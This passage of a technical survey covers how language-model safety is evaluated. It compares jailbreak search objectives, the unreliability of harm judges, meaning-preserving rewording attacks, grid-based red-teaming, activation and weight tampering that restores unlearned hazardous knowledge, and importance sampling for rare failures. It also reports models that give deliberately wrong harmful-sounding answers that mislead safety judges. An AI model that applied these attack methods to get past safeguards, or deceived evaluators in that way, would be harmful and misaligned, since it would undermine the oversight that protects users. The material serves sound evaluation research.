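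On an undefended model, a better phrase can raise the success rate nearly as much as a better objective. Geisler and colleagues also tried openings that a method called AdvPrefix had chosen to suit Llama 3 8B. These raised the fixed-phrase success rate from 35% to 70% on the undefended model, close to the 73% that the expected-score objective had achieved with the old phrase. On the model defended by a circuit breaker, the rate rose only from 2% to 14%. Combining the new openings with the expected-score objective gave 81% on the undefended model and 48% on the defended one. Much of the undefended model's apparent robustness was therefore due to an unsuitable phrase, while the choice of objective made more difference on the defended model.

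The new objective also takes longer to compute, because the model has to write answers and the judge has to score them. In one comparison, each step took about nine times as long on average. Even so, a fixed-phrase search with ten times as many steps did worse on Llama 3 8B for most of the running time.

### When the search finds the judge's mistakes

If the judge makes mistakes, the expected score is no longer the probability of harm. Suppose a judge answers only yes or no, flags a share $s$ of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share $w$ of harmless ones. If $r$ is the prompt's query risk, the expected score is

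$$s\,r+w\,(1-r)=w+(s-w)\,r$$

As long as $s$ is larger than $w$ and both are the same for every prompt, the score still rises with the risk. With $s$ = 0.97 and $w$ = 0.16, prompt A scores 0.17 and prompt B scores 0.40. Both values are too high, but the ranking is correct.

The ranking can fail when some prompts lead to answers that the judge misclassifies. For example, a prompt C might have a query risk of only 0.02 but produce harmless answers so oddly written that the judge flags half of them. Its expected score would be 0.51, so a search would choose it over B, although B is fifteen times as likely to produce harm. This can happen even if the judge is accurate on average, because the search selects the prompts with the highest scores. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that automated attacks often find ways to maximise an imperfect score without achieving what the score was meant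 to measure.

Geisler and colleagues' own results suggest that this happened to some extent. Their GCG attacks used the same HarmBench judge for the search and the final score, so those results can't reveal it. But they also ran a PGD-based attack that used one HarmBench judge in the search and another for the final score. Averaged over five models, the success rates were:

| Who judged, and how much of the answer | Fixed phrase | Expected score | Gain |
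|---|---|---|---|
| The search's judge, 128 tokens | 56% | 74% | 18 points |
| The other judge, 128 tokens | 53% | 62% | 9 points |
| The other judge, 512 tokens | 54% | 70% | 16 points |

Changing the judge halved the gain for answers of the same length. On Llama 3 8B, the expected-score attack did worse than the fixed-phrase attack, at 48% compared with 55%. Longer answers restored most of the gain, perhaps because the second judge needed more text to flag an answer as harmful. So the attack does produce more answers that the second judge flags as harmful, but the size of the improvement depends on the judge. The second judge is not fully independent of the first, since it comes from the same benchmark and may make some of the same mistakes.

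*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with more than 6,000 human labels of answers from four open models. It measured how often one judge, JailJudge, scored a harmful answer higher than a harmless one, where guessing would give 0.5. On answers from Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge got 0.64 under the fixed-phrase GCG attack and 0.48 under Geisler and colleagues' version. The drop is consistent with the second attack steering the model towards answers that mislead judges.

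However, people labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged, which excludes nearly all the obvious refusals. Accuracy near 50% on the flagged answers means that judges are bad at telling real successes from false alarms, a distinction the attack success rate depends on, but it does not mean that they guess at random on everything a model writes.

The same selection affects another of their findings, that human ratings of harmfulness stayed roughly level as the attacks progressed. The ratings cover only flagged answers, so a search could double the number of harmful answers without making any of them worse, and the average rating would not change. Level ratings therefore don't show that the search achieves nothing. Schwinn and colleagues suggest that attacks mainly stop the model from refusing.

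### One set of answers, four success rates

In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) had four judges score the same 596 answers, which people had already labelled. One judge is HarmBench's classifier, which was trained for this task. The other three are small chat models prompted to act as judges. Precision is the share of flagged answers that people also consider harmful, and recall is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags. The last column, calculated from Gao's figures, is the attack success rate according to each judge.

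| Judge | Precision | Recall | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 6% | 3% |

People considered 45% of the answers harmful, but a paper could report a success rate of 3% or 53% for the same answers, depending only on its choice of judge. The very low recall may be partly due to the wording of Gao's prompt, and larger chat models may do better.

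Adding harmless text can also change a judge's verdict. Gao took answers that the judges had correctly flagged and put innocuous sentences around them, without altering the harmful part. The chat-model judges failed to flag at least one version of 57% to 100% of the answers, compared with 3.4% for the trained classifier. But the classifier failed on 21 of 30 answers when the attack could use its gradients. Two people checked 80 of the successful cases and eventually agreed that every answer was still harmful.

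These failures make an attack look weaker than it is. Scoring errors can also make an attack look stronger than it is, and an expected-score search would exploit them. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, found that optimised text can substantially inflate a judge's score, and that a judge's resistance depends heavily on its model and prompt. In *D-Judge* (2026), a language model rewrote moderately harmful answers so that their meaning stayed the same but the estimated probability of harm rose or fell. A semantic judge's scores therefore still depend partly on wording.

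Real judges don't meet the calibration condition either. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports average gaps of 9.5 to 25.8 percentage points between the probabilities from ten existing safety classifiers and the actual frequencies on ordinary benchmarks. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites earlier findings that calibration gets worse under attack, and that a small average gap can hide large errors in the part of the range that matters. Geisler and colleagues also found that the HarmBench judge's scores are nearly always close to 0 or 1, so in practice their expected score is close to the share of answers that the judge flags.

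Gao and Schwinn and colleagues both correct for false alarms by multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision. For the HarmBench classifier, this gives 53% × 0.835, or 44%, close to the 45% from human judgments. The correction doesn't account for harmful answers that the judge missed. For Phi-3.5-mini, it gives 29%, which is further from the true rate than the original 36%.

Testers also can't carry precision over from one test to another. In Gao's data, the classifier flags 97% of harmful answers and 16% of harmless ones. Suppose a defence reduces the true success rate to 5% and these two shares stay the same. The classifier would then flag about 20% of answers, with a precision of only 24%. Applying the old precision of 84% would give an estimated success rate of 17%, more than three times the true rate. Testers therefore need new human labels for each attack and defence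 they compare, and Gao recommends labelling a sample of the same data.

When several models judge an answer, a majority vote helps against an attack that exploits a weakness in one particular model, but not when the judges share a weakness. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested attacks on models that judge the quality of answers. The attacks succeeded 73.8% of the time against the weakest judge, and a majority vote among seven different models reduced this to 19.3%. Schwinn and colleagues, however, found requests on which their judges agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong. Judges that classified 51% to 59% of answers correctly overall were correct on only 17% to 30% of the answers that all the other judges had misclassified.

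Judges also have to apply the right definition of harm. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) report in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* that some models answer attacks with instructions that sound harmful but are deliberately wrong. These answers fool judges and probably inflate success rates. Whether they should count as harmful depends on the criterion. Schwinn and colleagues' labellers rated willingness to comply, so instructions that wouldn't work could still count as harmful. A tester who wants to know whether an attacker gets real help would have to check that the instructions work, which takes expertise that neither a typical labeller nor a small judge model has.

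### Targeting a meaning

Lian, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack*, replace the fixed phrase with a meaning. Let $\mathcal Y_\Phi$ be the set of all answers that express the meaning $\Phi$, whatever their wording. The objective is their total probability:

$$\max_{x\in X}\ \sum_{y\in\mathcal Y_\Phi}P(y\mid x)$$

This equals the expected score for a judge that gives 1 to every answer in the set and 0 to every other answer. It has the same weak point, because some method is needed to determine which answers belong to the set. To do this, Lian and colleagues use a list of typical refusal phrases, followed by the HarmBench classifier.

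Lian and colleagues don't compute the full sum either. Their search maximises the probability of one representative answer, while requiring the prompt and answer together to read as fluent text. They argue that other wordings of the same answer then become likely too. In practice, the method is closer to the fixed-phrase objective than its definition suggests, but it can use any suitable answer as its target.

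The attack's average success rate across 26 open models was 99.71%. This does not show how much the objective contributed, because Lian and colleagues compared complete attacks with different search methods. The average was 84.43% when they computed the probabilities on the attacked model, and 99.71% in a version that computed them on Vicuna 7B, a model with more varied answers. They also used the HarmBench classifier to help decide when the search had succeeded, so some of the successes may be the classifier's false positives.

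On closed models, the attack's success rate was 46.67% for GPT-4.1, slightly above the 43.33% of the best earlier attack. For GPT-5, it was 18.67%, while every earlier attack in the comparison scored zero. A separate content filter blocked many of the answers that GPT-5 had begun to write, so the 18.67% measures the model and its filter together.

Beyer and colleagues propose an objective that needs neither a target nor a judge during the search. It makes the model's first token as unpredictable as possible, in the hope that some of the varied answers that follow will be harmful. This search cannot learn to exploit a judge, but a judge must still pick out the harmful answers afterwards, and its false alarms add up over many samples. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless answers. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues,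 an attack that relies on many samples had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after correction for the judge's precision.

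## Which inputs and internal states should be searched in a language model?

Every objective for a language model needs a region to search. For images, a small enough perturbation budget ensures that the altered picture still shows the same thing. Text has no natural equivalent limit, because tokens are discrete and even the smallest change, adding, removing or replacing one token, can reverse the meaning. Replacing "safe" with "unsafe" in "Which of these medicines are safe for children?" produces the opposite question. "What on this list can a child take without coming to harm?" has the same meaning as the original but shares few words with it. A limit on the number of changed words would allow the reversed question and exclude the harmless rewording.

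Testers have therefore searched four other kinds of region.

| Region | Who can reach it | What a failure there shows |
|---|---|---|
| Rewordings with the same meaning | Any user, even by accident | The answer depends on the phrasing |
| A grid of risks and prompting styles | Any user who tries | Which kinds of prompt cause harm, among those on the grid |
| Embeddings and activations | Anyone who runs the model on their own hardware | The model can still produce the behaviour when something disturbs its internal state |
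| Weights | Anyone who has the weights or can fine-tune the model | A little retraining brings the behaviour back |

### Rewordings that keep the meaning

*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) tested models that answer questions from a supplied passage, as a company's assistant might answer from the company's documents. The attack may reword the question but not the passage. It succeeds if the model's answer was faithful to the passage before the rewording and isn't afterwards.

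A rewording $q'$ of a question $q$ is in the region if each entails the other:

$$\text{Eq}(q,q')=\text{Entail}(q\Rightarrow q')\wedge\text{Entail}(q'\Rightarrow q)$$

The check must run in both directions because two questions can be closely related even though one covers only part of the other. For example, "Which European companies compete with this bank?" leaves out some of the companies covered by "Which companies compete with this bank?" A language model acts as the judge, and its instructions also require that both questions have the same correct answer.

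Some of the attacks replace single words and try thousands of candidates, too many for the judge to check. For these searches, Sharma and colleagues used a test that needs less compute, the cosine similarity between the two questions' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their meaning). This similarity was a poor substitute for ε. With minimum similarities from 0.75 to 0.95, one attack seemed to succeed on 92% to 100% of questions, but only 0% to 15% still counted as successes after the judge checked the meaning. Even at 0.99, the judge rejected at least three quarters of the apparent successes. The samples were tiny, probably 12 to 15 questions each, but the pattern was the same on both models tested.

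Attacks in which a language model writes whole new questions did better. The table shows accuracy before and after an attack adapted from *SECA* (2025), a search for rewordings that cause hallucinations. The first two models have open weights, and Sharma and colleagues tested the others through an online service.

| Model | Deliberately false passages (FaithEval) | Financial filings (FailSafeQA) | General topics (ANAH-v2) |
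|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% → 22% | 93.5% → 62% | 98% → 78% |
| Qwen3 4B | 64% → 36% | 98% → 82% | 100% → 80% |
| GPT-5-mini | 72% → 22% | 94% → 72% | 100% → 76% |
| GPT-5-chat | 92% → 38% | 96% → 82% | 100% → 90% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 82% → 36% | 98% → 46% | 100% → 60% |

Most of the largest drops are on FaithEval, whose passages contradict common knowledge. On this test, a model that ignores the false passage and gives the true answer from memory counts as hallucinating. The drops on general topics are a better guide to everyday use. The figures for the last three models are all multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 questions per dataset, although the captions give 100. With 50 questions, each figure could be off by up to about 14 points.

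The objective also influenced which failures the search found. On the open models, the search maximised the probability of a stock refusal, and 56% of the resulting failures involved refusing, hedging or claiming that the passage lacked the information. The share was 23% on the other models, where a judge's hallucination score guided the search. Refusing a question that the passage answers is a different fault from inventing facts.

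Some of the successful rewordings may not be equivalent to the original. In a sample of 150 examples, one person agreed with 82% of the judge's "equivalent" verdicts and another agreed with 89%. The two people agreed with each other no more often than with the judge, so it is unclear exactly which rewordings belong in the search region. In one published example, the original question asks for the best description of a disease, while the rewording asks how to classify an organism that causes such tumours. A search that rewards wrong answers will tend to find cases where the judge missed a change of meaning.

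Sharma and colleagues call their result a lower bound on faithfulness. If the judge's verdicts are right, the result is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, as with images, because the search may have missed a rewording that lowers accuracy further.

Testing several rewordings of a question reveals more errors than testing one. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to reword questions in ways that keep their meaning but cause wrong answers. They tested the rewordings on GPT-5, using factual questions that it had originally answered correctly. A single rewording caused an error on 9.9% of the questions, and at least one of five rewordings caused an error on 26.0%. If each rewording had the same independent chance of causing an error on every question, the figure for five would have been about 41%, so the errors are concentrated in some of the questions.

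There is also a trade-off between varying the wording and keeping the meaning. In the same paper's comparison of rewording models, Qwen3-8B kept the meaning 98.7% of the time but mostly produced near-copies. The specially trained model's rewordings were much more varied but kept the meaning only 87.5% of the time. A tester who insists on rewordings that are very likely to keep the meaning may end up testing almost the same question again.

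### Filling a grid of risks and styles

Rewording a prompt can also change the probability that a model gives a harmful answer, but a tester who wants to know which kinds of prompt cause harm needs to search beyond rewordings. A search for the single worst prompt tends to return many versions of the same trick. Quality-diversity search instead divides the prompts into cells and looks for the worst prompt in each cell.

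In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) sorted prompts into a grid of 154 cells, which combines 14 risk categories, such as privacy, with 11 prompting styles, such as role play. One judge model scores the harmfulness of the target model's answer from 0 to 1 and identifies the answer's risk category, and another identifies the prompt's style. An archive keeps the highest-scoring prompt found so far for each cell, so an empty cell accepts any prompt, even one that scores 0.01.

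If $\mathcal R$ is the set of prompts in the archive, $\mathcal B$ the set of cells and $r(x)$ the score of prompt $x$, the two usual measures are

$$\text{Coverage}=\frac{|\mathcal R|}{|\mathcal B|},\qquad \text{QD-Score}=\sum_{x\in\mathcal R}r(x)$$

Wang and colleagues trained four attacker models, each for some of the styles. On Llama 3.1 8B, the attackers reached 96% coverage and a QD-Score of 102.2, compared with 74% and 80.2 for the best earlier method. Dividing each QD-Score by the number of filled cells gives an average of about 0.7 for both methods, so the new attackers filled more cells on this model, but their prompts were no more harmful on average.

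*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) sorted prompts into 625 cells by how indirect they were and how much authority the writer claimed. A cell counted as filled even if the model's answer was harmless, so high coverage does not mean that the model is weak. The search filled 63% of the cells for Llama 3 8B, and 370 of those 394 cells had a harm score above 0.5. For GPT-5-Mini it filled 72%, and none scored above 0.5. The highest score for GPT-5-Mini was exactly 0.50 under every search method, including a random one, so this apparent ceiling may come partly from the way the judges scored refusals.

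High coverage does not mean that the model is safe either. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, studied models that grade the steps of a mathematical solution, but their argument applies to any grid. Suppose a tester can guarantee that the worst failure in a share $\rho$ of the cells has a severity of at most $s$, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then at most a share $1-\rho$ of cells can be worse than $s$, and the average over all cells of the worst severity is at most

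$$\rho s+(1-\rho)$$

But the worst failure on the whole grid can still have a severity of 1, because it may lie in one of the remaining cells. In a simulation with 576 cells, Shihab and Afrin "repaired" each cell that the search had visited, reducing its severity to about 0.02. When the search had covered 96% of the grid, the average severity was at most 0.04, but the worst remaining cell still had a severity of 0.62. As coverage rose from 55% to 82%, the worst severity did not change.

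In practice, even a visited cell has no such guarantee, since it may contain a worse prompt than the archived one. A worst-case guarantee requires a measure of distance between prompts. If severity changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and every possible attack is within distance $r$ of a tested one whose severity is at most $s$, then no attack can be worse than $s+Lr$. This bound is only useful if nearby prompts get similarly harmful answers. Text lacks a distance with that property, which is the same problem a tester faces when looking for an ε. Munshi and colleagues' two scales don't provide one, because two prompts can be equally indirect and claim equal authority but ask for completely different things.

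The choice of cells matters too. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a different list of styles could change their scores. Testing every cell in a grid gives no evidence about styles that aren't on the list.

### Continuous changes inside the model

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and each layer then computes further lists, called activations. These numbers can change by any amount, so a tester can use norms, gradients and PGD again. If the searched region $E$ includes the embeddings of every prompt in $X$, and $J$ is the risk of a failure, then

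$$\max_{x\in X}J(x)\ \le\ \max_{e\in E}J(e)$$

A proof that no embedding in $E$ causes a failure would therefore cover every prompt in $X$. PGD may miss the maximum, so a failed search is not a proof. Most points in $E$ match no sequence of tokens, so finding an embedding that causes a failure doesn't show that a dangerous prompt exists.

Refusal training appears to be fragile when a model's activations are changed. In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the activations of one layer at a time while 12 open models responded to 100 harmful requests. At its most vulnerable layer, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave harmful answers to 41% of the requests with random noise and 82% when they used a gradient to choose the direction of the change. For Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, the figures were 45% and 74%.

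Gu and colleagues describe these changes as small, but their formula gives the noise the same mean and standard deviation as the activation. The added vector is therefore as long as the original, which is a severe disturbance. They report that 89% of the requests succeeded with random noise on at least one layer of the Qwen model. The results for single layers are better evidence, because each request had 28 chances to succeed, one per layer, and the judge's false alarms add up across them, as they do over repeated samples.

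### Changes to the weights

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed comparison of inputs, activations and weights. They applied eight unlearning methods, which are meant to remove particular knowledge, to Llama 3 8B Instruct, targeting its knowledge of hazardous biology. They saved each model at eight stages and added one published model, for a total of 65. They also tested nine existing versions of Llama 3 8B, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests.

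Each model was tested with five input attacks and six tampering attacks. The tampering attacks changed the embeddings or activations, removed some of the weights, or fine-tuned the model on harmless or relevant text. The unlearned models were scored on their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing gives about 25%.

| Model | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
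|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Circuit breaker | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

In an input-only test, the circuit breaker would appear to have removed nearly all of the knowledge, but tampering restored most of it. For six of the eight methods, a single step of fine-tuning raised accuracy by more than 25 points. Tamper Attack Resistance withstood tampering best, but it left the model hardly able to hold a conversation, with a score of 0.12 on a conversation test, compared with 0.78 for the original model.

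Fine-tuning rarely made a model look safer than the strongest input attack did. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of five input attacks on 64 of the 65 unlearned models. Che and colleagues then tried a private AISI input attack that most of the team could not see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models.

These estimates can be far too high. For the circuit breaker, tampering gave 66%, while the best input attack gave only 28%. Most of the unlearning methods fell between 57% and 71% after tampering, so these results are a poor guide to which method resists prompts best. The results of milder changes, such as removing a few weights or fine-tuning on harmless text, tracked the success of input attacks more closely across models.

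Heavy tampering can also damage a model so much that it agrees to harmful requests but can no longer give useful help. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) therefore counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. They ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, tuning each attack to each model. Every model, including five with special defences, reached a harm score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1.

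### Can tampering stand in for unknown prompts?

Failures that require changing a model's activations or weights can affect safety when the weights are open or stolen, or when a service lets customers fine-tune the model. They may seem irrelevant to a closed model whose users can send it only prompts. Tampering is a direct threat to open-weight models, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found that most technical reports on the leading ones include no tests of it.

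Che and colleagues argue that, for closed models, tampering tests stand in for prompts that nobody has found yet. They compare this to requiring a building to withstand loads well beyond those its designers expect. To test the idea, they used linear regression to predict the success of the strongest input attack from the results of a few other attacks. They held out one unlearning method and one input attack at a time to simulate a new defence and a new threat. Including tampering attacks among the predictors raised R², the share of the variation that the prediction explains, by 0.05 to 0.1.

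Part of this gain could be luck. Che and colleagues compared the best set of four input attacks with the best set of four attacks of any kind. With one input attack held out, there were 5 possible sets of input attacks and 330 possible sets overall, so the best of the 330 was more likely to score well by chance. On the other hand, the two strongest input attacks were very similar, so the regression could often predict one from the other without tampering results. Che and colleagues argue that a truly new attack might differ more from the known ones, which would make tampering tests more useful than this experiment suggests. Tampering did not consistently improve predictions of the average input attack.

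The reply is strongest when the question is whether training has removed an ability or only suppressed it. If one step of fine-tuning restores most of a model's lost accuracy, the knowledge was probably still there, and an unknown prompt might uncover it too. Longer fine-tuning on relevant material could instead teach the model the answers. A tester can check for this by fine-tuning a model that never had the knowledge in the same way.

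The reply also depends on the new model and attack resembling those in the comparison. All of Che and colleagues' models came from one 2024 model with 8 billion parameters. The fine-tuning attacks usually did not outperform Cascade, a strong private attack that spreads its prompts over several conversational turns. Success on one set of biology questions only weakly predicted results on a different biology test.

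Passing a tampering test would be more informative than failing one, but so far almost every model fails. If fine-tuning is usually stronger than any prompt, a model that withstands fine-tuning will probably withstand prompts too, while a model that fails the test may still resist every prompt.

Even a pass on a tampering test could be misleading if developers have trained the model to answer differently after tampering. *Fool's Gold* (2026) describes models that learned to give flawed answers once an attack had removed their refusals. Across eight models, 51% to 90% of the answers to hazardous requests contained fatal errors after the attack. A tester might conclude that such a model lacks the knowledge, but a prompt that got past the refusals without changing the weights might still get a correct answer.

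## How likely is a rare failure?

A prompt that gets a harmful answer proves that a model can fail, but a developer can't tell from it how often the model will fail in use. The model may give that answer half the time or once in a billion tries, and users may send such a prompt every day or never. To release a model responsibly, a developer needs to estimate how often it will fail as well as list its failures.

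### One in a million

Suppose that each query has an independent one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer and that users send a million queries a day. The expected number of failures is one a day. The probability of at least one is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 1-e^{-1}\approx 63\%$$

About 37% of days therefore pass without a failure, while some have two or more. In a footnote to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) treat the expected number of failures as equal to the probability of at least one, which is accurate only when the expected number is far below one.

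The 63% figure also depends on failures being independent. If they come in bursts of 100, perhaps because a prompt spreads on social media, the average can still be one a day even if 99% of days have none.

The expected number of failures grows in proportion to use. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a figure of 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At one failure per million, that would mean 2,500 failures a day. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does the same multiplication for several models and finds that the ratios between their failure rates change with the definition of failure.

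Random testing is a slow way to measure such small probabilities. A tester needs about three million tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million. If the rate is one in a million, measuring it to within about 10% takes around 100 failures, and so about 100 million tests. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that the same precision takes about $10^{11}$ samples for a one-in-a-billion failure.

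### Learning from weaker agents

Testers can estimate how often a rare failure happens with fewer tests if they concentrate the tests where failure is likely and then correct the estimate for the uneven sampling. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) did this in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* for agents trained by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). One agent drove a simulated car and failed if it hit a wall. Another controlled a simulated human body and failed if the body fell over. The tester can choose the starting condition $x$ (the shape of the track or the pose of the body), but the rest of the run is partly random.

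Their method needs a predictor $f(x)$ of the probability that the agent fails when started from $x$. The finished humanoid agent failed only about once in 110,000 runs, too rarely to train a predictor on its own failures, so Uesato and colleagues used records of earlier, weaker versions that had failed far more often. They also gave the predictor the stage of training at each run as an input, so that it could make predictions for the finished agent. The predictor can be wrong about the overall failure rate, because overstating every risk by the same factor doesn't change which starting conditions the tester chooses.

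To find a failure, the tester draws many starting conditions at random, runs the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails. To estimate the failure rate, the tester draws a starting condition from its normal distribution and accepts it with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$. A condition with a predicted risk of 0.01 has a 10% chance of acceptance, and one with a predicted risk of 0.0001 has a 1% chance. Failures from the first condition then count for a tenth as much as failures from the second. If $c_t$ is 1 when run $t$ fails and 0 otherwise, the estimate after $T$ runs is

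$$\hat p=\frac{Z}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{c_t}{\sqrt{f(x_t)}}$$

where $Z$ is the average of $\sqrt{f(x)}$ over ordinary starting conditions. The division cancels the preference for risky conditions, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions. This holds even for a poor predictor, as long as it never gives zero to a condition from which the agent can fail. If the predictor is exact, the square root gives the smallest possible random error.

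| Runs needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, guided by the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the failure rate, guided by the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The first two rows are medians over five agents. An estimate counts as successful if it has a 95% chance of being within a factor of three of the true rate. The median savings were 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid when finding a failure, but 14-fold and 34-fold when estimating the failure rate. Estimation saves less because it has to include every kind of failure in the right proportion, whereas a search can stop at any failure.

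Random testing made the humanoid agent look safer than it was. It would have needed more than 300,000 runs, which is more than the agent's whole training had used, to have a 95% chance of finding a single failure. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the agent, random testing found no failures in 36 of them and so could not rank those 36. The guided estimate identified a version that was more than three times as robust.

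The method relies on the finished agent failing in similar ways to its predecessors. If late training introduces a new kind of failure, the predictor directs tests away from it and the estimate will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running random tests and using the estimate from those if they find several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing.

### One question, ten thousand answers

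A language model can fail at random even when the prompt stays the same. Angell and colleagues took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, and sent them with no attack added. They recorded each model's greedy answer, which takes the most likely token at every step. Then they randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request and had a judge model score them all.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with a harmful answer among 10,000 |
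|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With few answers per request, Llama 3.1 8B failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B, but from about 1,000 answers per request it failed on more. This can happen when two models have the same average risk but spread it differently across requests. Suppose one model always fails on one request in a hundred and never on the others, while a second has a 1% risk on every request. With one random answer per request, both fail on 1% of requests on average. With 1,000 answers per request, the first still fails on 1% of requests, while the second fails on almost all.

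The 74.0% for Llama 3.1 8B is the share of requests with at least one flagged answer, which is a poor guide to how often a user would see one. A request with a one in 10,000 risk of a flagged answer on each try has a 63% chance of being counted in that share. The share may also include some safe requests, because the judge's false alarms add up over so many answers.

### Sampling from a failure-prone copy

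A better measure is each request's query risk. Estimating it by brute force for 313 requests took more than three million answers per model. Angell and colleagues reduced that number with importance sampling, the technique behind the driving and humanoid estimates. They drew answers from a copy of the model that is more likely to fail, then weighted each answer to correct for the change.

Let $p(x\mid c)$ be the probability that the original model gives answer $x$ to prompt $c$, and $q(x\mid c)$ the probability that the copy does. Let $h(x,c)$ be 1 if the judge calls the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. The query risk and its estimate from $k$ answers $x_i$ drawn from the copy are

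$$Q(c)=\sum_x p(x\mid c)\,h(x,c)=\sum_x q(x\mid c)\,\frac{p(x\mid c)}{q(x\mid c)}\,h(x,c)$$

$$\hat Q(c)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i\mid c)}{q(x_i\mid c)}\,h(x_i,c)$$

Suppose a prompt has only two possible harmful answers. The original model gives answer A with probability 0.0008 and answer B with probability 0.0002, so the query risk is 0.001. The copy gives A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.05. Each A then has a weight of 0.0008/0.4, or 0.002, and each B has a weight of 0.0002/0.05, or 0.004. In 1,000 answers from the copy, a tester can expect about 400 As and 50 Bs. Their weights add up to 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct risk of 0.001. In 1,000 answers from the original model, the tester would expect one failure and have a 37% chance of seeing none.

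To make the copy, Angell and colleagues shift the model's activations so that it refuses less often. A strong shift produces more harmful answers, but also answers that the original would hardly ever write. They keep the copy close to the original in two ways. At each token, they can mix in some of the original model's probabilities, so that the copy can still give any answer the original could. They can also let the copy write only the first few tokens and have the original finish the answer. To match the original model's own harmful answers as closely as possible, they try many combinations of shift strength, amount of mixing and switching point on a tenth of the requests.

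Angell and colleagues report that their estimates match brute force with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 answers are enough to estimate risks of around one in 10,000. They also tested for two faults that need no harmful request, inventing facts and agreeing too readily with the user, using 20 leading questions for each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as random sampling at every sample size, and it helped most with excessive agreement, the rarer fault.

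The brute-force answers are a weak check at the lowest risks. With 10,000 answers, a risk of one in 10,000 produces one failure on average, so the reference value is very uncertain. The comparison also leaves out every request for which brute force found no failure. Some of the published estimates are as low as $5\times10^{-12}$, which is too low to confirm with any practical amount of sampling.

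### Failures that the copy misses

Importance sampling is right on average, but a single estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose that the copy in the example gives A with probability 0.5 but B with probability only 0.0001. Each A now has a weight of 0.0016 and each B has a weight of 2. About 90% of the time, 1,000 answers contain no B, and the estimate is close to 0.0008. The rest of the time, at least one B appears and raises the estimate to about 0.0028 or more. The estimates still average 0.001, but a tester who repeated the test three or four times could easily get about 0.0008 each time and trust it.

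Yang and colleagues call this problem under-coverage. As B's probability falls, B appears less often and the error becomes harder to detect, so stable results can still be inaccurate. Long answers make the problem worse because the weight is a product over all the tokens. If the original gives each token of a 200-token answer 1.02 times the probability that the copy does, the answer's weight is about 52.

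Liu and colleagues' tests of the method are consistent with occasional very large weights. On a tiny story-writing model, one opening led to a toxic story about once in 80,000 tries. With 14,336 samples, random sampling would find no toxic story about 84% of the time. The method of Angell and colleagues returned zero in only 11% of runs, and its average estimate was about a third too high. But its estimates were no more precise, with a standard deviation of $3.7\times10^{-5}$, slightly more than the $2.9\times10^{-5}$ expected from random sampling.

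The method did poorly in a second test, on Llama 3.1 8B with 1,024 samples. The average estimates for three categories of harmful request were off by 31%, 44% and 129%. Part of the reason may be that the copy of the model, which was meant to fail more often than the original, was badly tuned. In the first category, it gave harmful answers 2.3% of the time, compared with 2.6% for the original. These failures were also fairly common, so a special method had little room to improve on ordinary sampling.

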